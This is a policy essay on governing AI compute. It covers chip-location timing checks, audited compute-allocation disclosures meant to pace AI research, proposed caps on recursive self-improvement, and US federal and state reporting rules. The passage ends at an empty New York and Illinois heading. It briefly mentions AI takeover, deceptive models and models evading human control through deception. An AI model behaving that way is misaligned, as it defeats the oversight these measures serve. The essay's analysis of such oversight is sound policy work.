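Another proposal, which requires less of each chip, has an auditor send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips and time the replies. A chip that replies late may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. Reply times can also limit where a chip might be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds can be no more than about 500 kilometres away. This can confirm which continent a chip is on, and sometimes which country, but not its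 address.

No chip will resist a government with enough time and equipment, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends aiming for hardware that shows visible signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors put on equipment. Inspectors still have to visit the data centre to check for these signs, so they need to know where it is.

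## How a company divides its chips between research, safety work and customers

A model's training compute total leaves out much of the computing that went into making it. Researchers run many experiments on algorithms and data before a large training run, and few of them count toward any model's total.

AI systems do a growing share of AI research. A coding agent that writes an experiment, launches it and reads the results runs on inference compute, which totals of training compute normally omit. In 2026, several groups therefore began to ask how a company uses all its chips.

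Most of them wanted to slow, or "pace", AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines pacing as delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing.

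Lifland argues that delaying training runs isn't enough. If researchers keep improving their algorithms while a run waits for approval, the accumulated improvements may make the next model a sudden leap once the run starts. Someone could also steal the unused improvements. To slow the research itself, a regulator has to know how many chips the research uses.

As a first step, Lifland proposes a compute allocation disclosure, a regular, externally audited report of how a company divides its chip-hours among uses. A week later, on 17 November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how a company could produce one.

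### Logging every job

The company first builds a database that accounts for every chip-hour it uses. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user (an employee or a customer's account). Entries for research also list the code and datasets. Entries for inference give the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output is used for training.

In Dean and Larsen's invented sample log, an employee's training script uses 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s. One customer uses 310 chip-hours on Google's chips to process 41 million tokens, and another uses 0.4 chip-hours on Amazon's chips to process 52,000. Both customers get about 130,000 tokens per chip-hour. An auditor who knew the usual rate for each model and chip could look for jobs far below it. If a job logged as a customer's processed only a tenth of the usual tokens per chip-hour, the chips might be doing something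 other than serving that customer.

Research entries also record which agent started a job and which further jobs it started. If an employee asks an agent to improve a training method and the agent launches 200 experiments, an auditor can use these links to trace all 200 back to that request instead of working out the purpose of each experiment separately.

### Turning chip-hours into shares

A new chip can do more computation in an hour than an old one, so the company converts all chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100. An hour on the older A100 counts as about 0.32 H100-hours, based on the two chips' top speeds in 16-bit arithmetic.

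The conversion rate can change the result greatly, because one chip may be twice as fast as another at training and four times as fast at serving customers. Imagine a company that uses 100,000 H100s for all its research and 100,000 chips of this faster kind to serve customers. If it counts every chip equally, research takes 50% of its compute. If each faster chip counts as two H100s, research takes 33%, and if each counts as four, it takes 20%. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion rates, but a regulator that wants to compare companies probably has to set the rates itself.

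Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs. The most important category is capabilities research, which covers running experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing training data, training more capable models, and using AI internally in any way that supports this work. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spare machines on standby and new racks it hasn't started using.

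Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented companies, one of which has moved chips away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
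| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the headline figures of 66% and 20%. Customer work belongs in those rows if the company trains on it, because it then helps to build the next model. In this example, pacing frees 46% of the company's compute. About 70% of that goes to customers, so the company would have more to sell while its research slowed.

In the blog version of the proposal, also called *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a stricter cap of 15% on capabilities research. They roughly estimate that this cap, if it started in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (extremely rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up more durable rules.

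### Publishing and auditing

Under the proposal, the company might publish every two weeks the share of its chips that went to each use, along with its method, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

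A sample of 30 projects is good for detecting large errors. If a tenth of the compute in this category belonged to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45% for a single report and 91% across four reports. Readers would still have to recognise a misclassified project from the company's own description of it.

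According to Lifland, auditors would check that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company has no other chips. For the second check, they would need an inventory of the company's hardware, which they could compare with chip sales and cloud bills. They would also have to look for work that the company does on rented machines.

AI Futures Project imagines auditors who have as much access as a trusted employee. They may need it, because automatic checks are at an early stage. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that technical tools for verifying what AI chips are doing aren't ready to deploy. The survey is about treaties between countries, where inspectors can expect much less cooperation than an auditor the company has hired.

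Lifland considers publication desirable but not essential, so a company could give the verified shares to a regulator confidentially. Dean and Larsen prefer publication through a channel with penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that California already requires from large developers, and later move to financial reports or a dedicated law. A chief executive who could be liable for a wrong figure would have a reason to check it carefully.

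### Where capabilities research ends

Some research makes a model both safer and more useful. For example, training a model to notice its own mistakes makes it more reliable and better at writing code. Dean and Larsen count all such work as capabilities research, because their definition covers any compute that improves capabilities at all.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much as capabilities work rather than too little. They want a definition that experts can apply without much disagreement, and under which cutting capabilities work slows progress even if companies relabel their projects. The simplest such definition counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work. But they exclude narrow safety work and narrow product development, so that companies can still use their chips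 for safety and people outside the companies can use the models.

They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This makes the accounting much easier, but compute records will always be poor at detecting progress that comes from an important idea a researcher had without using many chips.

If a company's chips for capabilities research are capped, a broad definition of that research would also count safety work that improves capabilities. This safety work would then compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same limited chips, and a company under commercial pressure might cut it first. Under a narrow definition, the company could instead describe much of its ordinary research as safety work.

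AI Futures Project doubts that regulators could tell safety research from capabilities research, since the company knows far more about its projects than they do and most projects are a mixture of both. Its August proposal tried to avoid relying on that judgment. Companies would devote at least 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research, and would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety research chips for capabilities research would therefore pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

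The main drawback is that safety researchers may avoid using the company's best methods if they have to publish them, which would make their work less relevant to its actual models. AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a 5% minimum for published safety research. When modelling the full proposal, it also assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending an extra 5% of the company's compute on capabilities research. The proposal leaves only 5% for official capabilities research, so this spillover would double the effective amount.

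### Customer work that the company may not read

Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the AI company doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Dean and Larsen's log has no transcripts for these customers, but it records the account, model, chip-hours and number of tokens. An auditor can therefore find out how much a customer used the model, but not what they used it for.

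This matters because a customer could be doing AI research on the company's behalf. For example, the company would record its chips as serving a customer if a contractor bought access to a model, used it to generate training data, and sold the data back to the company.

AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on customers' data. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce the allocation if the penalties were harsh, but it would still prefer auditors inside the company.

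If a tenth of the ordinary customer work in Dean and Larsen's examples were disguised research, it would use about 2% of the company's compute without pacing and 5% with pacing. The 2% is small next to the 66% the company openly uses for capabilities, but the 5% would make the true capabilities share 25% instead of 20%. An auditor therefore needs to know more about a company's customers as the company shifts more of its chips to them.

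### Holding the error to 6%

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. That figure is an estimate, not the result of a trial audit. They say in the blog version that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail.

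If the 6% refers to the company's total compute, a company that reported 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%, or two-fifths more than a 15% cap allows. With an error of that size, a regulator could still distinguish the two companies in the table, at 66% and 20%, but couldn't tell whether a company was just above or just below the cap. The regulator could allow for the error by setting the cap lower than the level it wants.

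### What a regulator can infer from the shares

A series of these reports could show a regulator what a company prioritizes and whether that is changing. If a company promised to move chips from capabilities research to safety, the next few reports should show whether it did.

In Dean and Larsen's example, the share that goes to safety research could be lower or higher than 4%. It could be lower because the "other research" included in the 4% may be product development, and higher because safety research that also improves capabilities is counted in the 64%.

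A regulator that wants to know how fast research might move also needs to know the company's total compute. A company that cut capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its compute while expanding from 1 million to 3.3 million H100-equivalents would do as much of it as before. Similarly, if better methods made research three times as efficient, 20% of the same compute would achieve what 60% had achieved earlier.

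Pacing therefore has to track what models can do as well as how many chips are used to develop them. This objection fits Sam McCandlish's account of Anthropic's progress. AI Futures Project likewise wants governments to measure capabilities directly and adjust the required shares in response. It also points out another weakness of a constant share, since most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. It would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research.

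Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls limits on compute easy to measure and agree to, but fairly easy to game. He would combine them with safety standards that a company must meet before it continues, and with direct limits on how much progress it can make at a time. Disclosing how a company allocates its compute would help regulators enforce the compute limits, but they would need tests of the models to enforce the other two.

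Regulators can't tell from these shares whether the safety work succeeds. Two companies could each devote 11% of their compute to it, and one might find a reliable way to detect deceptive models while the other finds nothing. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) presents an economic model of how a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The model relies on the assumption that safety research produces knowledge that reduces danger.

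In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the initial probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Taking the chips from capability research instead delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models. A regulator could use the reports to see which group lost chips when the safety share rose, but it would have to examine the research itself to find out whether the danger had fallen.

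### Proposals for required disclosure

In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The aim is to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in that work, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The share of compute a company spends on research doesn't show whether people or AI agents choose the experiments. Two companies might both use 64% of their compute for capabilities research, but a better model could speed up research much more at a company where AI agents choose the experiments than at one where people do. Logs of internal AI use would provide part of the answer, though a regulator would also have to ask who makes the decisions.

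The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would make pacing conditional on that kind of information. The government would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. A company that exceeded that level would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications.

California may go further. On 7 December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. CBS News describes it as a bill to slow AI advancements and better manage the risks of AI, in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

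Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill that would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, showing how much computing power goes to safety work and how much to advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the share of a company's compute that goes to recursive self-improvement and set a waiting period before a new model could help train other models inside the company. California's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter and change them as needed.

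The cap covers recursive self-improvement, which depends on what AI does, while the report covers the broader category of capabilities research, which includes experiments that people design and run. Some experiments are hard to classify, such as one that a person designs, an agent codes and a second agent analyses. Records of which agent started each job would help, but the law would still need a rule for these cases.

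A monthly average could also hide short bursts of work. A company that used 60% of its compute for self-improvement during the first ten days of a month, and none for the rest, would average 20%. If the law capped the monthly average, the company could do a lot of self-improvement work in those ten days without exceeding the cap. A daily or weekly limit would prevent this, and auditors could check it from the same logs.

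The bill's combination of a cap and a wait has some support from the people who proposed the disclosures. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026; LessWrong usernames) judge caps about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. Politics aside, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has larger long-term benefits. Lifland adds that a wait is hard to verify without a full account of the company's chips, since an auditor has to make sure that none is running the restricted model.

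Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not say which five. If that becomes the legal test, covered labs will have to report their compute and will face a limit on it, but speed will determine which labs are covered, and the state will need a way to measure it. The cost of independent evaluation is also undecided.

The bill had considerable political backing. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November that the state be able to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package, introduced on the same day as Becker's bill,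 that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require plans for shutting down unsafe systems. To enforce a moratorium, auditors would have to establish that a company was doing no such work, whereas to enforce a cap they would have to measure how much it was doing.

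## Federal reporting duties in the United States from 2023 to 2026

From October 2023, the federal government sought reports on very large training runs and computing clusters. This was simpler information than California's bill would require, which is a monthly account of companies' chips. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the federal reports in January 2025. The federal measures of 2026 mainly concern access to models that are nearly ready for release.

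### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". It also covered any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster.

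The Commerce Department's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) repeats the definition of a dual-use foundation model, which is based mostly on what a model can do. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful for many kinds of task. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with these abilities meets the definition even if safeguards prevent users from accessing them.

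The order required reporting above compute thresholds of 10^26 operations for most models, 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and 10^20 operations per second for clusters. Commerce was supposed to update these figures as the technology changed.

Developers had to report on four subjects:

- Current and planned training, including the physical security and cybersecurity that protected the training process.
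- Who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how they protected them.
- The results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.
- Anything else about the model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security.

Owners of large clusters had to report that the cluster existed, where it was, and how much computing power it had.

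So cluster owners, unlike developers, had to report a compute figure. From the named subjects alone, Commerce would have known that a run exceeded 10^26 operations, but not whether the total was 1.1 × 10^26 or ten times that. The fourth subject was broad enough for Commerce to ask developers for the total.

Biden told Congress in *House Document 118-75* that other parts of section 4.2 added record-keeping and reporting requirements about foreigners who used American cloud services, for instance to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The requirements also covered foreign resellers of those services. The legal basis for the requirements was an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity.

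### A defence law as the basis

The duties on American developers and cluster owners rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President make sure American industry can supply the country's defence. It allows the President to demand reports and records, inspect a company's books and premises, and take sworn testimony. It specifically allows this for studies of industry's ability to support national defence. An earlier President had delegated these information-gathering powers to the Commerce Department, which gave them to the Bureau of Industry and Security, its office for export controls and surveys of defence-related industries.

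The Bureau then had to explain why defence planners needed safety reports from AI companies. It gave four reasons:

1. Makers of military equipment, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI. The government needs to know how many American companies are developing the largest models, so that it can decide whether to encourage more of this work.
2. An unreliable model could cause a fatal accident in a weapon or aircraft, so the government needs to know how companies train and test their models.
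3. An enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly protected model.
4. Foreign adversaries or terrorists could use the models themselves, and the government has to prepare for what they might be able to do.

A yes or no from each company would nearly be enough for the first purpose. The other three need test results and descriptions of security measures. None of the four needs an exact total of training compute, which may be why the order didn't require one.

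The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, says the order was driven by concerns about broad social harms, including algorithmic discrimination and job losses, while its authority for testing and reporting came from a Cold War defence law. This objection has less force against the reporting duties, because section 4.2 concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks, security and reliability, and the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. The connection to defence is weaker for a company that sells only to consumers, although an enemy could still misuse its model.

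The proposed rule would only have collected information. It would not have let officials delay a training run, require a safeguard or block a release. It also did not set up inspections, although the Act would have allowed officials to look at the records behind a company's answers.

### What companies filed under the order

Without waiting for a permanent rule, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. According to the Federal Register text, the Bureau used this survey to collect the information that section 4.2 required.

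Companies therefore reported under the order, but their answers are confidential. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing them unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence. The public can't learn from the survey how large any company's training runs were, or whether officials changed a decision because of the answers.

The survey was also a poor way to find unknown developers, because the Bureau chose the recipients and might never have sent the questions to a company that had kept its plans secret. A single set of answers also goes out of date quickly, because a company can plan, train and release a model within a year. The proposed rule would have replaced the survey with regular reports and made companies responsible for identifying themselves.

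### Who the proposed rule would have covered

The Bureau published the proposal on 11 September 2024. It applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. The Bureau's definition of a company included universities and research centres.

The Bureau expected between zero and 15 well-resourced technology companies to exceed the thresholds. The low end was zero because the training threshold was higher than the compute of "all or virtually all models in use". The range was still wide for an agency that had already conducted a mandatory survey. Either the survey had not established how many companies exceeded the thresholds, or the Bureau preferred not to reveal the number.

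With a small group of companies reporting, officials could have read every answer closely and followed up by telephone, which would be impossible with hundreds of filers.

The Bureau resolved some of the problems with counting compute. It counted a combined multiplication and addition as two operations. Companies had to calculate a cluster's speed without "sparsity", a feature that lets chips skip some of the zeros in a calculation and lets manufacturers advertise a higher speed. The reporting duty covered a cluster only if its machines were linked by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second, since slower links make a group of chips much less useful for training one large model.

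The Bureau measured a cluster by its theoretical maximum in "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying the number format. If the operations were counted in 8-bit arithmetic, about 51,000 H100s would reach the threshold instead of 101,000.

A company also had to report "any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations. The definition of training included both pre-training and later stages such as reinforcement learning, but the text didn't specify whether to add the stages together. Suppose a company used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. It had to report them if they counted as one run, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, but not if they counted as two.

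The word "any" also made the first stage of reporting broader than the definition in the order. A company training a huge weather model would have had to notify the Bureau, even if the model had no dangerous abilities. This would have done little harm, because the notice was short and officials could drop the matter afterwards.

The Bureau intended to use a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data, which had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations. Under the proposed rule itself, such a model would have triggered a notice only at 10^26 operations.

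### The short notice and the longer answers

Companies would first have emailed the Bureau to identify any run or cluster above the thresholds. The Bureau would then have sent them detailed questions.

| Filing | When it was due | What it had to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 15 January, April, July and October | Runs or clusters above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months |
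| Answers to the Bureau's questions | 30 days after receiving them | Training plans, security, ownership of weights, test results and other safety information |
| Corrections | 14 days after the Bureau called a filing incomplete | The missing information |
| Clarifications | 7 days after further questions, with extensions possible | Explanations of earlier answers |
| Statement of no activity | Each of the seven quarters after a notice, if there was nothing new | Confirmation that the company had no run or cluster to report |

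Companies had to report every three months on their plans for the next six months, so a run planned well in advance would first appear in a notice three to six months before it began. For example, a company planning to start a run on 1 September 2025 would include it in its notice of 15 April, which covered plans up to 15 October. If the Bureau sent questions on 1 May, the company's answers would arrive by 31 May. Even with a round of corrections, officials would have a description of the company's security more than two months before training began, when there were not yet any weights to steal.

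The Bureau had no deadline for sending its questions, so it could also have lost that time by delaying. A company that decided in late April to start a training run in May would not have had to tell the Bureau until July.

Officials would have learned from the first notice that a run was above the threshold and roughly when the run was due. The proposed text didn't require the notice to include the expected compute total, the number of chips or the length of the run. The Bureau could have asked about these in the second stage, because the list of subjects for that stage was a minimum.

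The order required owners to report a cluster's location and total computing power, but the four subjects the Bureau said it would ask about all concerned models. To carry out the order, the Bureau would have needed to add questions about each cluster's location and total computing power.

Test results would have come later than the other information. A company reporting a planned run could describe the tests it planned, then supply the results in answer to questions after a later notice. Quarterly reporting therefore suited the early facts about a run better than test results, because a company might finish its tests and release the model weeks before the next notice was due.

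The statements of no activity would have been a check on companies that forgot to report or might have preferred not to. A company that gave notice in April 2025 and planned nothing else would have had to confirm this every quarter until January 2027. To hide a new run, it would have had to make a false statement to the government rather than fail to send an email. But the requirement applied only to companies that had already given notice, so a developer that never came forward would have had nothing to confirm.

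### What the Bureau was still deciding

The Bureau invited comments until 11 October 2024, particularly on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store the information. It had chosen the quarterly schedule partly to make the burden predictable for companies.

The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive". The combined answers would have included the training plans, security measures and dangerous-capability results of most leading American AI companies. They would have been more useful to a thief than any one company's records, which was a good reason to collect only what officials expected to use. But officials might then leave out a question in 2024 and need the answer in 2025. The Bureau could reduce both risks by separating a short notice from the detailed questions, since it could then ask one company for more without asking everyone.

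The threshold was harder to correct later than the questions. Regulators can ask each company different questions, but only after the company sends a notice, and a developer below the threshold never sends one.

### Revocation in January 2025

Trump rescinded Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Comments on the Bureau's rule had closed 101 days earlier, but the Bureau had not made the rule final. Even if the rule had taken effect at the end of 2024, companies would have had only one reporting date, 15 January, before the rescission.

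The quarterly system therefore produced no evidence about how well it worked, including how often companies changed their plans between notices, how many runs would have been close to the threshold, and whether the answers were useful to officials.

Revoking the order didn't repeal the Defense Production Act or cancel the earlier delegation of its survey powers to Commerce. A later President who wanted similar reports could start from the same legal argument and a proposal that already contains definitions, deadlines and questions.

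### Voluntary access under the June 2026 order

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary framework for AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

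Partners are involved partly to protect critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, could use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers had the same tool.

Defense One (2026) reported that an earlier White House outline had included asking for 90 days of access, but that the White House abandoned that version after companies complained about overregulation. The final order also bars federal agencies from imposing licensing or preclearance requirements on AI products. The Congressional Research Service describes the result as an expansion of voluntary national security oversight.

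None of the framework's three elements is a report on compute. The nearest thing to run information is the planned date of release to partners, which the government needs in order to fit in its 30 days. It doesn't need to know when training began or how many chips were used.

Officials can learn much more about a model's abilities from access to it than from any of the facts in the 2024 notices, but they get access late. Under the 2026 framework, a developer can train a model and use it internally for months before the 30 days begin, or decline to take part. Commerce could have learned about a well-planned run months before training under the 2024 proposal. That notice would still have helped under the 2026 framework, since an agency that knew which large runs were under way could have planned its tests and asked why a developer hadn't offered access.

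### Export controls and an unpublished framework

On 12 June 2026, Commerce also used a compulsory power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concluded that the combination amounted to licensing in practice, despite the order's ban on licensing requirements.

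Officials only have to identify a model to withdraw it. They need evidence of what it can do and who can use it, and a record of how long it trained would add little. Information about the training run would be more useful for avoiding a confrontation over withdrawal, because officials who knew about a model earlier could raise concerns before customers depended on it.

The Trump administration has refused to release information about its AI testing framework, The Information reported in November 2026 (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether companies have to provide compute totals or training dates along with their models. Companies deciding how to train their next models may not know either, unless officials have told them privately.

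### Outside auditors by the end of 2026

A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to the Transformer briefing *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026).

How much the government learns about compute from a company's auditor depends on which records the auditor can open and what the auditor has to pass on. An auditor with access to chip logs could check a developer's compute total and look for runs the developer hadn't disclosed, which the 2024 proposal had no procedure for doing. An auditor who only reviews the company's safety policy could do neither. A rule about auditors should therefore specify which records they can see, as well as the date by which companies must hire them.

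### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues identify three serious federal bills on frontier AI in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. In comparing the bills, Hashim and colleagues mention no duty in any of them to report total training compute. However, the bills give compute and training dates different roles.

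The SAFE AI Act has the most direct connection to compute. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of it on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, lists its main requirements as safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier companies. A discussion draft followed, which Hashim and colleagues say would let CAISI, Commerce's centre for AI standards and testing, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or "inputs to the development of frontier models".

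Compute is an obvious input, and CAISI could hardly enforce a limit on it without records of how much each company used. The power to set such a limit would therefore probably lead to compute reports even if the law did not separately require them. The records might cover all of a company's research chips, not just the ones that trained a particular model.

A limit on growth would also require more accurate figures than a threshold does. Suppose CAISI allowed each new model at most three times the training compute of the last, and a company reported 10^26 operations for its old model and 3 × 10^26 for its new one. If each figure could be wrong by up to 30%, the true increase could be between 1.6-fold and 5.6-fold. Errors would partly cancel if the company used the same method both times, so CAISI would need to specify the method as well as the limit.

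The SAFE draft would also place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment. A company would therefore have to tell the evaluators when employees were about to start using a model. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release distributed by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification. A developer would have to identify the model to get approval, so the government would learn about it before the public did. Because approval is tied to release, the requirement wouldn't necessarily reveal a large training run at its start or a model that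 the company kept for internal use.

The *FRONTIER Act* uses compute mainly to define which models it covers. The July version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification". Companies therefore have to add the stages together, which avoids the main ambiguity in the 2024 proposal.

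The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature. Releasing weights takes no training compute, so this definition makes little sense for counting compute. It also leaves unclear how to treat other kinds of later training, such as a second period of pre-training on new data.

Duties in the July version also depend on the company's size. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, explains that every developer with a model above the threshold would have to produce transparency and incident reports. "Large" developers would also have to publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and register. A developer is large if, over three years, it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that spent $5 billion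 but had no product to sell would fail the revenue test and so avoid the framework and the audit.

The framework has nine required elements, including tests for dangerous capabilities, protection of the weights and a review before internal use. It does not have to include a compute total or a training schedule. A regulator could learn from it how a company decides whether to start using a model, but not when the next decision is due.

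The July version also lets the regulator raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. The regulator would have to review the threshold at least every two years and take better algorithms into account. But once better algorithms made it possible to train equally capable models with less compute than the threshold, the regulator could not lower it to cover them.

A company that has trained one model above the threshold would remain a frontier developer, but its smaller models wouldn't count as frontier models. Anthropic's recent disclosure suggests this already matters, because some Claude models below 10^26 were among the most capable of their time. Those models would fall outside the company's required safety framework unless it chose to include them.

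Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so these details may change. Hashim and colleagues call the revised version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could still require compute reports if Congress didn't.

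## State frontier laws and the European comparison

Three states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws on frontier AI while Congress debates. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU's AI Act covers the same subjects but also requires developers to record how much compute they used.

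### Who California's law covers

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to begin with a "threshold analysis" of whether the law applies to them. The full text, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a foundation model as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

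A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The law therefore covers a company from the first day of a large enough training run, long before release. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that earned $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would become a large developer in January 2028.

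| What the developer provides | Which developers | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large | The public | Reviewed every year, with major changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All, with extra content from large ones | The public | At or before release |
| Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large | Office of Emergency Services, confidentially | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
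| Report of a critical safety incident | All | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law without facing that fine.

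### What California doesn't ask

SB 53 does not require a developer to state its compute total, the length of a run or the location of a cluster. Its rules for developers mention computing power only to define who is covered.

The transparency report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and explain how far outsiders took part in them. The release date is the only training-run milestone on the list, and it would be public anyway. In the safety framework, a large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights, but not where it stores them.

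The state can easily go months without learning about a new model. Suppose a company trains a model from January to March, uses it internally from April and releases it in September. The first document the law requires about that model is the September transparency report. The Office of Emergency Services might read about a large company's model earlier, in a quarterly summary, but only if the company had assessed the risk of using it internally.

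A developer also doesn't have to file the calculation that decides whether the law applies. If it wrongly concludes that the law doesn't apply, it sends nothing, and the Office can't distinguish it from a developer that never trained a large model. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

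California has since begun to build a system for outside checks. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two laws from September 2026. SB 813 creates government-approved verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, starting in 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire a verification organisation or an auditor.

### New York and Illinois

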